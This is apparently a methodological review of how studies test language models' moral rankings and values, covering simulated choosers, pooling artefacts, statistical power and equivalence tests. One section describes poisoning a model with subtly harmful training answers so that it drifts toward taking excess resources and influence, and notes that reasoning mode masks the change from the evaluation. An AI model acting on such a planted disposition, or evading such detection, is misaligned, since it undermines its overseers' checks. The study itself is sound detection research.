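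A more general remedy is model recovery, which generates data from several rival models, fits all of them to each dataset and counts how often the model that generated the data is selected. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) did this for models of human decision-making. Its most complex model often lost to simpler ones on data it had generated, probably because it contained all their rules. For moral rankings, a useful rival would be a chooser with strict priorities, which never betrays a friend and considers care only when loyalty isn't at stake. A model based on weighted sums might predict this chooser's answers very well by giving loyalty a large weight, but it would still wrongly imply that preventing enough suffering could justify a betrayal.

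The same issue affects an analysis of language models' own choices, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of people whom a self-driving car might hit, and between jokes, cities and isotopes. They suspected that a model's choices are inconsistent because it has several consistent rankings and uses a different one each time. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own weight and some random guessing. On synthetic data from the same kind of mixture, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

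On the car dilemmas, the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.89 equally weighted rankings. Recovery was poor at that number in the simulations, so there is little reason to trust the individual rankings for that model. The fit for Qwen 3.6 35B used 2.85, well within the range where the method works.

But synthetic data from a mixture can't show whether the method reports several rankings when the truth is something else. The results for Gemma 4 31B suggest that it might. Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking with independent noise could explain this model's choices in the car dilemmas, and rejected this even when the prompt and the order of options were fixed. Yet the mixture put all its weight on a single ranking. Something other than multiple rankings is probably affecting the model's choices, and it could be affecting the other models' choices too. Chawla and colleagues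 acknowledge that their method can't separate multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They could find out how serious this is by simulating a chooser with one ranking and correlated noise, and counting the rankings the method reports.

### Do language models rank moral principles?

Studies of whether language models have consistent rankings disagree sharply. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models on four topics and found a coherent ranking in all 28 cases, with an average accuracy of 94.4% on choices left out of the fitting. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much less order. The difference may come partly from the models and topics and partly from the tests, and simulated choosers can help separate these causes.

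Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each breaking one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity (purity). In one example, a boy throws rocks at cows. In another, a former general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. The prompt showed two situations and asked which was morally worse. The researchers read the model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2", so there was no sampling noise. The seven principles make 21 pairs. Each of five models produced 12 choice sets, one for each combination of six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and two presentation orders. This gave 60 choice sets in all.

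A set passed the single-order test if one ranking agreed with the majority choice in every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed, but only 8 did when the ranking had to hold with at least 90% probability in every pair. In a separate test, 13 sets were consistent with a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues conclude that most sets had weak or unstable orderings. Neither their paper nor its supplementary tables report a run with a chooser whose ranking was known, so it is unclear how many sets a model with a firm ranking would pass.

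A chooser with random majorities gives a lower bound. Of the $2^{21}$ (2,097,152) possible patterns of majorities over 21 pairs, only 5,040 correspond to a ranking, so this chooser would pass 0.24% of the time, or about 0.14 sets in 60. The 36 sets that passed are far more than that, so the choices clearly have some order.

Suppose a simulated chooser has a firm ranking, but odd wording reverses each of its 21 majorities independently 3.4% of the time, which is less than one reversal per set on average. Some reversals only swap adjacent principles and leave a valid ranking, but others create a cycle, so the chooser passes about 60% of sets, the same share as the real models. This is only an illustration, since real reversals are more likely between principles that the model considers almost equally important, but it shows that a model could nearly always follow its ranking and still pass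 only 60% of sets.

Random reversals don't explain all the failures, however. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both failed on the second-most severe set of descriptions, in both presentation orders, and each time the only cycle involved authority, emotional care and loyalty. Independent reversals would be very unlikely to produce a cycle among the same three principles all four times. This is the study's best evidence of a real cycle, at least for those three descriptions.

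Some of the passes are also doubtful. For Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, there were five sets of descriptions for which both presentation orders produced a ranking. In all five, the two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other, with 95 of 105 pairs changing direction. In those pairs, the model favoured the same position both times, whichever description was there. These cases account for 10 of the 36 passes. If the seven principles always appear in the same list order, a program that has no values and always answers "1" also passes all three tests, and reversing the presentation order reverses its ranking. A mistake in relabelling the reversed answers would look similar. Running a chooser with a known ranking through the same code in both orders would rule that mistake out.

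The mixture test has a different weakness. If every ranking in a mixture that puts $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ also puts $a$ above $c$, the probabilities must satisfy

$$P_{ac} \geq P_{ab} + P_{bc} - 1$$

A chooser that picks $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ 99.9% of the time, but $a$ over $c$ only 99% of the time, breaks this rule even though it almost always follows its ranking. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90% test failed the mixture test. A chooser with one ranking, whose error rate for each pair is a random number between 0 and 10%, always passes the 90% test. But each triple of principles has a one in six chance of breaking the rule, and there are 35 triples, so this chooser almost always fails the mixture test. Choices can therefore fail the mixture test without being disordered. A failure is also consistent with the better predictions that Chawla and colleagues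 got from mixtures, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly.

### What pooling can create

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, a common step in studies of moral choice. Four of the five models now passed both the single-order test and the mixture test, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture test on all 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact, meaning that averaging produced an order the individual choices didn't have.

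An example with three options shows how that can happen. The numbers are the probabilities of choosing the first-named option.

| | $a$ over $b$ | $b$ over $c$ | $a$ over $c$ | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $a$ |
| Another set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | $b$ beats $a$, $c$ beats $b$, $a$ beats $c$ |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $a$ beats $c$ |

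Each set is a cycle and breaks the rules for mixtures, but their average is a ranking that passes both the single-order test and the mixture test. Wasson and colleagues give an example of the reverse on the single-order test, where two consistent sets have an average that is a cycle. This can't happen on the mixture test, since an average of sets that pass it always passes too.

However, a chooser with a real ranking can produce the same numbers. Suppose a simulated chooser ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$ and follows this ranking 65% of the time in every pair, but also has a position bias that adds 25 percentage points to whichever option comes first. If $a$ comes first against $b$, $b$ against $c$, and $c$ against $a$, its probabilities of choosing the higher-ranked option are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40. With the presentation reversed, they are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90. These are the two cyclic sets in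 the table, and averaging them recovers the planted ranking, which neither set shows on its own. So we can't tell from the data alone whether pooling created an order or uncovered one.

In this study, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons, so averaging the two orders of the same descriptions is a reasonable correction. Averaging over the six severity levels is harder to defend, because it combines different descriptions, which a model may have good reasons to rank differently. The paper reports only the average of all 12 sets. The published probabilities are enough to average just the two orders at each level, which would separate the effect of order from the effect of severity.

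Random choosers also help in interpreting the pooled results. If a chooser's probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, a single set almost always fails the mixture test, but the average of 12 such sets almost always passes because the averages cluster around 0.5, where the rules are easy to satisfy. A pooled pass on the mixture test is therefore almost no evidence of moral structure. A random chooser's pooled majorities are still random, however, and pass the single-order test only 0.24% of the time. Four of five models passed that test, which suggests a real tendency common to the sets.

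It is less clear what the tendency consists of. All four pooled rankings have physical care first and loyalty last. But people had rated the physical-care descriptions as more serious than the loyalty ones at every severity level, so the models may be responding to how bad the acts are rather than to the principles. Wasson and colleagues state that the pooled rankings match none of the models' individual sets. In their tables, this is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking in both presentations of the fourth severity level.

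### Value ladders and the expected 100%

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency in another way. They took statements from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three better and three worse. Each statement and its variations form a ladder of seven tiers, with the original in the middle. A model that prefers an outcome to a fixed alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative.

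Ajayi and colleagues compared every tier of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each and with both orders of the options. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which counts as monotone if it never falls from one tier to the next. They expect nearly 100% of a coherent model's curves to be monotone. The share averaged 59.5% over 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

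The expectation of nearly 100% is an assumption, because neither the paper nor its appendices report a test with a planted or simulated coherent chooser. A rough calculation shows why one is needed. Suppose a chooser has a perfectly ordered set of preferences, but some irrelevant disturbance reverses each of the six steps independently 8% of the time. The share of monotone curves is then

$$0.92^6 \approx 0.61$$

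or 61%, slightly more than the real average. This is an illustration and not an estimate of the models' error rate. Its purpose is to show that a rule requiring six correct steps in a row turns a small error rate into a large number of failures.

Random sampling is one possible source of error. If a chooser's true win rates rose evenly from 20% to 80%, and its 20 answers per tier were independent, each step would appear reversed 18% to 21% of the time. The actual runs used temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer, so most repeated answers were probably the same and sampling noise was probably much smaller. Ajayi and colleagues describe a resampling check that would help settle this, but their tables don't include its results.

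Another possibility is that the ladders were unclear, which the researchers checked more thoroughly. They had GPT-5.5 audit 146 ladders and kept a ladder only if the model preferred the higher tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons, found no strong evidence that the steps changed something besides the intended property, and put all seven shuffled tiers in the right order. This left 100 ladders. The check on the intended property was the weakest, because only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it outright and the researchers counted the 115 inconclusive results as passing.

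The tested models also agreed with the ladders when they compared two tiers directly, choosing the higher one 97.3% of the time. This does not rule out unclear steps, because the figure covers all 21 pairs of tiers, including easy ones such as the best against the worst. If all the disagreement was between the six pairs of neighbours, the models reversed about 9% of those, close to the 8% in the illustration. But unclear steps do not explain the result for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. It chose the higher tier 99.4% of the time, which allows reversals in about 2% of neighbouring pairs and would leave about 88% of its curves monotone. Only 58.6% were, so the case for real incoherence is much stronger for that model than for the average.

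Ajayi and colleagues also included a shuffled baseline. For each ladder, they used 80% of the comparisons to predict the rest from the ladder statement's tier and the identity of the fixed statement. They measured how often the prediction gave a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the ladder statement than to one in which it didn't. The average was 91.8%. When they shuffled the tier labels, it fell to 66.4%, which is still above 50% because the models choose some fixed statements more often than others. This is good evidence that the tiers influence the models' choices. It doesn't show what share of monotone curves to expect from a coherent model, because they applied the shuffling only to the predictions.

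A flat curve counts as monotone, so a program that always picks the first option, ignoring the content, has a win rate of 50% at every tier and scores a perfect 100%. Flat curves can be reasonable, since even the worst version of a good outcome may beat a trivial alternative, but they make the score hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 had the flattest curves in the study, and with reasoning it had both the highest share of monotone curves and the lowest share with a significant upward trend, 58.0%. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a significant upward trend in 86.1% of its curves, but only 25.3% were monotone. Part of the difference in monotonicity between these two models may therefore reflect how often their choices respond to the tiers at all. Counting only the curves that rise somewhere, and running simulated ordered and indifferent choosers through the same 210 comparisons per ladder, would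 give the score a meaningful top and bottom.

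## How weak a value the pipeline can detect

The opposing personas of Andersen and Dichas separated the attentive models' scores by at least 20 points out of 60, a gap that even a crude questionnaire could detect. A value that a model picked up in ordinary training could be much weaker. To find the weakest value the pipeline can detect, a team has to plant the same value at several strengths, or doses, and see at which doses detection fails.

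Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained each version of a model on 6,000 medical questions and answers and defined the dose as the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The comparison model was trained only on correct answers. Training on bad advice in one field tends to make a model behave worse elsewhere, so the test questions were unrelated to medicine. There were 30, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task needed. A second model classified each reply by whether the tested model had declined.

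Kaplan tested the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of replies in which the model declined.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the pipeline would have passed a positive control at the 100% dose, but it found nothing at 75%. The planting had still changed the model's dispositions at 75%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave a drop of 30 points, and a reading of the model's activations had moved 71% of the way to its value at the full dose. The null result may still be correct about how the model behaves when it reasons, since the model gave harmful answers to only 2% of new medical questions with reasoning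 on, compared with 42% with reasoning off.

### Reading off the limit of detection

The most direct method is to train several models at each dose, run the pipeline on all of them and plot the share of models in which it detects the planted value against the dose. The limit of detection is the dose at which this curve reaches a chosen rate, usually 80%. Suppose a team plants "loyalty above care" in 20 models at each of five doses. The dose is the share of training examples in which the preferred reply sides with a friend because of loyalty, and the other examples are neutral.

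| Dose (invented) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pipeline reports the value | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The false-positive rate, measured at a dose of zero, is 5%. The pipeline detects the planted value in 45% of models at a dose of 20% and in 85% at a dose of 40%. Linear interpolation between these points gives an 80% detection rate at a dose of about 38%. This estimate is rough because the 85% figure comes from 17 detections in 20 models, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 66%. Testing more models at doses near 38% would narrow the estimate, while testing more at a dose of 80% would add almost nothing.

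Training a hundred models is expensive. Kaplan used a cheaper method, training one or two models per dose and comparing the change in score with the minimum detectable effect. The minimum detectable effect was 3.2 points for the 75% dose with reasoning on and 8.0 points for the 25% dose with reasoning off. If the change grows evenly between tested doses, it reaches these values when roughly four fifths of the training answers are harmful with reasoning on, and roughly a third with reasoning off. Detection therefore takes more than twice the dose with reasoning on, even though a smaller change in score is enough. Without a dose curve, the minimum detectable effect in points gives little indication of how strong a value must be to be detected.

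Kaplan also gave every model the questions twice to measure how much the score moves when nothing has changed. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about what chance would produce. But the unmodified model's score differed by up to 3 points between servers, nearly as much as the 3.2-point limit. The doses with reasoning on ran on different servers from the comparison model, so the limit of four fifths is less certain than the intervals suggest.

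### Intended and realised doses

A dose curve is accurate only if its horizontal axis shows the dose the model received, which can differ greatly from the dose the tester requested. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to set the balance between utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They changed the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat as it judged everyday dilemmas. The model had to begin its reason with "From a" and the name of one of the theories, and they measured the probability of the utilitarian name relative to the deontological one.

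The table shows the realised utilitarian share for each target. In the third row the alternative theory is justice instead of deontology, and in the last row the researchers only stated the desired weights in the prompt.

| Target share | No intervention | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit dilemmas | 62.5 | 94.6 | 79.3 | 64.3 | 56.9 | 46.6 | 19.5 | 1.2 |
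| DailyDilemmas | 42.7 | 97.0 | 82.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 22.7 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Reddit dilemmas, justice | 62.1 | 99.0 | 86.9 | 69.5 | 61.8 | 23.2 | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| Reddit dilemmas, prompt only | 62.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 36.8 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

On the first dataset, the results follow the targets fairly well. On DailyDilemmas, lowering the target from 50 to 40 moved the outcome from 53.5 to 22.7, a drop of 31 points for a step of 10. The unmodified model's share, 42.7, lies between those two outcomes. Setting the target to 40 would therefore push the model 20 points towards deontology, although a tester would expect it to plant almost nothing. The weakest utilitarian value in the published results is a shift of 11 points, at a target of 50. Targets between 40 and 50 might produce weaker values, but the results don't include any.

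The opposite error appears in the justice row. A target of 50 should lower the utilitarian share by 12 points, but the realised share was 61.8, almost the same as with no intervention. A tester who recorded only the intended dose would count a correct report of no change as a miss. Prompting gives even less control over the dose here, since a stated weight of 80% produced a share of 99% and a stated weight of 20% produced a share near zero.

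Calibration reduces these errors. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards traits such as sycophancy and had another model score each trait from 0 to 100. They measured the score at several steering strengths on ten questions and fitted a curve that never falls. They then used the curve to find the strength that should produce a requested score, and tested it on ten new questions. In Qwen3-8B, requests for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. The average error across seven traits was 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. But 6 of the 28 requested scores in Llama, 8 in Qwen and 14 in Gemma could not be reached at any strength.

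Even after calibration, the weakest sycophancy dose was about a third weaker than intended, and weak doses matter most for the limit of detection. Testers should report both the intended and the realised dose, and plot detection against the realised one. They should take the realised dose from the installation check, since a questionnaire that misses a weak value would also record its dose as zero. Even this check is limited. Human readers in *Where Paths Split* found that 81% of the steered Llama model's explanations matched the theory named at the start, so the realised share describes the names somewhat better than the reasoning behind them.

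### How many items a weak value needs

The number of items largely determines how small a change in score a pipeline can detect. Suppose a planted model and a neutral model answer the same $n$ items. Subtracting one score from the other on each item gives $n$ differences with a standard deviation $s_d$, and the standard error of their average is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$. The average is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The two constants, which *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses to calculate the power of paired comparisons, add up to 2.80:

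$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = \frac{2.8\, s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.4 points with 6 items and about 0.34 points with 100. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many items.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* has six items for each foundation, so a change of 1.4 points per item shifts a foundation's total by about 8 points out of 30. That is more than the 7.6-point gap between care and purity among politically moderate Americans. With this standard deviation, a pipeline that tests one foundation at a time would often miss a planted value large enough to close that gap.

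For six items even this figure is too low, because the team has to estimate the standard deviation from the same six differences. The t distribution allows for that uncertainty and raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.57 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect is then about 1.7 points. With 100 items the correction hardly matters. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, applies the correction to 40 pairs and gets a minimum detectable effect of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

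An instrument with very few items may be unable to detect a planted value of any strength. One common test flips the signs of the item differences in every possible combination and counts how many combinations give an average at least as extreme as the real one. Five items have 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so no planted value could be significant. The ten-split permutation test has the same limitation.

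The pipeline can sometimes detect effects smaller than the minimum detectable effect. An effect half as large still produces a significant result about 29% of the time, so a single null result is weak evidence that such an effect is absent, and a single positive result doesn't prove that the pipeline can detect it reliably.

For forced choices, the standard deviation depends on how often the two models choose differently. If they disagree on a share $p$ of $n$ dilemmas, the minimum detectable difference in the share of loyal choices is about $2.8\sqrt{p/n}$. With 200 dilemmas, the minimum is 6 percentage points if the models disagree on 10% of them and 11 points if they disagree on 30%. A planting method that makes choices erratic increases disagreement, which makes a real shift harder to detect.

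### Repeated runs, related items and many tests

Asking the same six items a hundred times produces 600 answers, but it can't replace more items. Each item difference has two sources of variation. Items respond differently to the planted value, with a variance $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$, and a model's answer varies from run to run, adding a variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ to each difference. With $m$ runs per item, the standard error of the average is

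$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/m}{n}}$$

Repetition reduces only the second variance. Suppose the two variances are 1.00 and 0.44, which give the example's standard deviation of 1.2. By the simple formula, running six items a hundred times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 1.37 to 1.15 points, and more runs can't lower it below 1.14. Using the same 600 answers for six runs of 100 items lowers it to 0.29. If the team treated the 600 answers to six items as independent, it would calculate a minimum detectable effect of 0.14 points, about an eighth of the correct value.

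If a claim concerns only those six items, variation between items doesn't matter, and more runs make the answer more precise. But a claim that a model values loyalty covers more than those six items, so variation between items still matters.

The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of results per item and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same item. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools with 13 runs per task, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so 13 runs of one task were worth between one and about five independent results. Rewording an item helps only a little more than repeating it, since in Kaplan's data the correlation between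 wordings of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

Models can be related too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how 25 models that grade text respond to reworded instructions. The models came from six providers, and models from one provider often share training data and methods. When the researchers grouped the models by provider, two of their four claims no longer held. Twenty planted versions of one base model are also related, so the same caution applies to them.

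Testing many hypotheses raises the limit further, because each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the roles of 100 real employees, and they published the power of their comparisons. A single paired comparison across 100 respondents can detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. But the 37 models form 666 pairs, and the Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/666. The smallest detectable difference at that threshold is 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 at the same threshold would take almost three times as many respondents.

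Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each significant result, so the power calculation's 0.48 standard deviations is the worst case. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe it as comfortably below the differences between models on their overall score. This comparison doesn't work, because the overall score runs from 0 to 1 and isn't in standard deviations. The power calculation would have to be in the score's units to support it.

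In a moral questionnaire, comparing every pair of five foundations takes ten tests. With 100 item differences per comparison and a standard deviation of 1.2, the strictest threshold used to correct for ten tests raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.34 to 0.44 points. A team that has written down "loyalty above care" could avoid the correction by testing only that pair. But if the team will search all ten pairs in an ordinary model, it has to search all ten in the positive control too.

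### A null result across nine languages

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether a model's moral judgments reflect the institutions of the places where a language is spoken. If they do, a model might tolerate bribery more when asked in Bengali than in Danish, because corruption is more common in Bangladesh than in Denmark. In the first of two studies, six models, asked in nine languages, gave 48,128 ratings of how acceptable various actions were. Some scenarios, such as paying an official for a permit, depended on whether institutions work, and others were private dilemmas.

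None of the predictions held. Ratings varied across languages about as much for the institutional scenarios as for the private ones, with average standard deviations of 0.188 and 0.200. Pairs of languages whose institutions differed more also tended to differ more in their ratings, but the correlation of 0.38 was not significant (p = 0.10).

Powdthavee also found that the prompt's language affected the ratings (F = 9.141, p < 0.001), although it explained less than 0.2% of the variance. The pipeline can therefore detect some effect of language, but this doesn't establish that it could have found a gradient from less corrupt to more corrupt countries, which is a particular pattern among nine averages. The correlation between a language's average rating and its country's score on an index of clean government was −0.33, which has the predicted sign. Its 95% interval ran from −0.93 to 0.84, so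 the data are compatible with a very strong gradient in either direction.

By a standard approximation, a test for an ordinary correlation across nine languages has 80% power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.82. The 48,128 ratings add little power because they make each language's average more precise without adding languages.

Powdthavee's second study also concludes that the first null was a failure of the test, but for a different reason: naming an institutional failure triggers a uniform response learned in safety training, which hides differences between languages. Scenarios that left the failure unstated did vary more across languages than private dilemmas (p = 0.007). However, the main planned comparison, between unstated and stated failures, was not significant (p = 0.086), and neither was the correlation with institutional distance across all nine languages (0.16,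 p = 0.21). The correlation rose to 0.52 (p = 0.03) only when Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing the data. The explanation may be right, but the small number of languages is enough to account for the first null.

A planted gradient would have distinguished the two explanations. The easiest version is a simulation that adds a gradient of known size to nine language averages, with realistic noise, and increases it until the test detects it 80% of the time. If the test missed even a steep gradient, adding languages would be more urgent than rewriting the scenarios. In a second version, researchers would instruct the models, in each language, to tolerate corruption to a degree that follows the index. This would also test the translations and the reading of the answers.

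### Showing that a value is absent

An equivalence test can establish that a value is absent for practical purposes, which a non-significant result can't do. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and conclude that the value is absent in this sense only if the data rule out effects beyond the margin in both directions. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to choose and justify the margin before they see the data.

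A dose curve can justify the choice of margin. Suppose a team suspects that a model doesn't favour friends over strangers. The team writes 100 dilemmas in two versions, one about a friend and one about a stranger, and has the model rate how wrong it would be to refuse help. The loyalty effect for each dilemma is the difference between its two ratings. The team first tests models with planted loyalty. At the 10% dose, the average difference is 0.2 points, and readers can't distinguish the models' advice from that of neutral models. At the 20% dose, it is 0.5 points, and readers notice that the advice favours friends. The team therefore sets the margin at 0.5 points in either direction, or slightly lower to allow for uncertainty in the curve.

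The unplanted model then shows an average difference of 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the 90% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3. This is inside the margin, so the team can conclude that any preference for friends is weaker than the one readers noticed. With six dilemmas and the same average, the interval would run from −0.9 to 1.1. Neither result is significantly different from zero, but only the first supports a claim of absence. If the true difference is zero, the team needs about 50 dilemmas for an 80% chance that the interval falls inside the margin.

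The margin should be based on the dose at which the value starts to affect something that matters, as measured by the installation check. If it were set at the pipeline's own limit of detection, a worse instrument would make it easier to declare a value absent. A six-item questionnaire, for example, would get a margin of 1.7 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) follows a similar principle without planted values. It sets a margin of 5 percentage points for differences among its best models because the gap between them and the next group is 30 to 48 points.

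Researchers without such an anchor can still report the narrowest margin their data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and treats the results as bounds on what the data exclude, not as proof of equivalence. One bound was so wide that the paper calls the result inconclusive rather than null.

A finding of equivalence also applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan's model trained on data with 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the comparison model when both reasoned before answering, which meets a 5-point margin. With reasoning off, the same two models were 30 points apart.

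## Structure that appears without moral organisation

Kaplan's dose experiments showed how a pipeline can miss a value planted in training. The opposite error is to report moral structure in a model that has none. Planted moral values can't expose this error, because the structure is present in every planted case. Organised results can also come from the wording of the items, a search for the best match, answering habits, or preferences unrelated to morality. A control that detects one of these sources often fails to detect the others.

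### A circle of values without respondents

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* used embeddings to test whether Schwartz's circle of values requires any answers at all. The material was a revised Schwartz questionnaire with 57 items, three for each of 19 narrow values. The raw embeddings all resembled one another, because the items have so much ordinary language in common, and hardly any items came out as opposites. A circle needs opposites, so the researchers subtracted the average embedding from each item's own:

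$$y_i' = y_i - \frac{1}{57}\sum_{j=1}^{57} y_j$$

They then computed the correlations between the 19 values and drew a map by multidimensional scaling, as Schwartz does with people's answers.

The correlations agreed well with those from people in 49 countries (r = 0.74, or 55% of the variance). The map was roughly circular, with power opposite universalism. After the researchers rotated it to fit the human map as closely as possible, the congruence was 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, where 1 means the same pattern. The average internal consistency of the three items for each value was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.70 in human data. Replacing the embeddings with random numbers gave −0.05.

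Rotating one map to fit another always improves the match, but even the best rotation gives an average congruence of only about 0.27 for two maps of 19 randomly scattered points. The congruence here is too high for rotation to explain, so the circle is in the wording.

This doesn't make the human circle an artefact. Psychologists wrote the items to express a theory of which values go together, and people may describe values in similar language because the values have similar motives. But a language model learns from text, so it could reproduce the circle by giving similar answers to similar sentences. The same explanation may apply to internal directions that form a circle, since embeddings are also taken from a model's internal states.

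Wording doesn't fully determine how people's answers group together, and the exceptions are useful for designing controls. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) compared embeddings of the wording of 50 personality items with the answers of 874,434 people. Pairs with more similar meanings tended to get more similar answers, but the correlation was only 0.46. The embeddings were particularly poor at capturing direction. People answer items about opposite ends of one trait in opposite ways, but the embeddings of these items were about as similar as those of items about two different traits (0.58 and 0.57). Yanitski and Westbury also describe a study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording, plausibly because the symptoms occur together in the same people.

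A team that finds a circle in a model's answers should therefore run the same analysis on the item embeddings and report how much the answers add. It can also plant a pattern that contradicts the items' wording. Achievement and benevolence lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so the team could prepare 40 personas in which the two values always rise and fall together. If the pipeline still puts them on opposite sides, its map reflects the items' wording. The personas of Hyland and colleagues couldn't provide this test because they followed the meanings of the value names and so matched the wording.

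### Finding a match by looking for one

Studies that compare a model's factors with human ones have to decide which factor corresponds to which, and they usually pair the most similar ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how much agreement this produces by chance. Their workplace survey, which the models answered in the roles of real employees, consisted of four questionnaires. They extracted three factors from each model's answers to each questionnaire and paired them with the human factors. A loading is a number that expresses how strongly an item reflects a factor. If item $i$ has the loading $a_i$ on the human factor and $b_i$ on the model's, Tucker's congruence coefficient is

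$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Choosing the best pairing raises this number. The formula also gives high values whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. Suppose four items load 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 on the human factor and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 on the model factor. The strongest item on each factor is the weakest on the other, yet $\varphi$ is 0.97.

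To find the chance level, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a permutation null. They shuffled the item labels in the model's table of loadings, so that the loadings of one item might now belong to another, repeated the pairing and recalculated $\varphi$. They did this 500 times. If $k$ of the shuffled tables match the human factors at least as well as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{501}$$

The real congruence counts as evidence only if few shuffled tables reach it.

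| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |

On work performance, the seven models that didn't pass had no valid factor solution, so every model the researchers could test was above chance. On work engagement, one model's congruence of 0.856 was just above the conventional threshold of 0.85 but still within the range of the shuffled tables. A congruence of 0.83 can therefore be strong evidence on one questionnaire even though 0.86 is almost no evidence on another.

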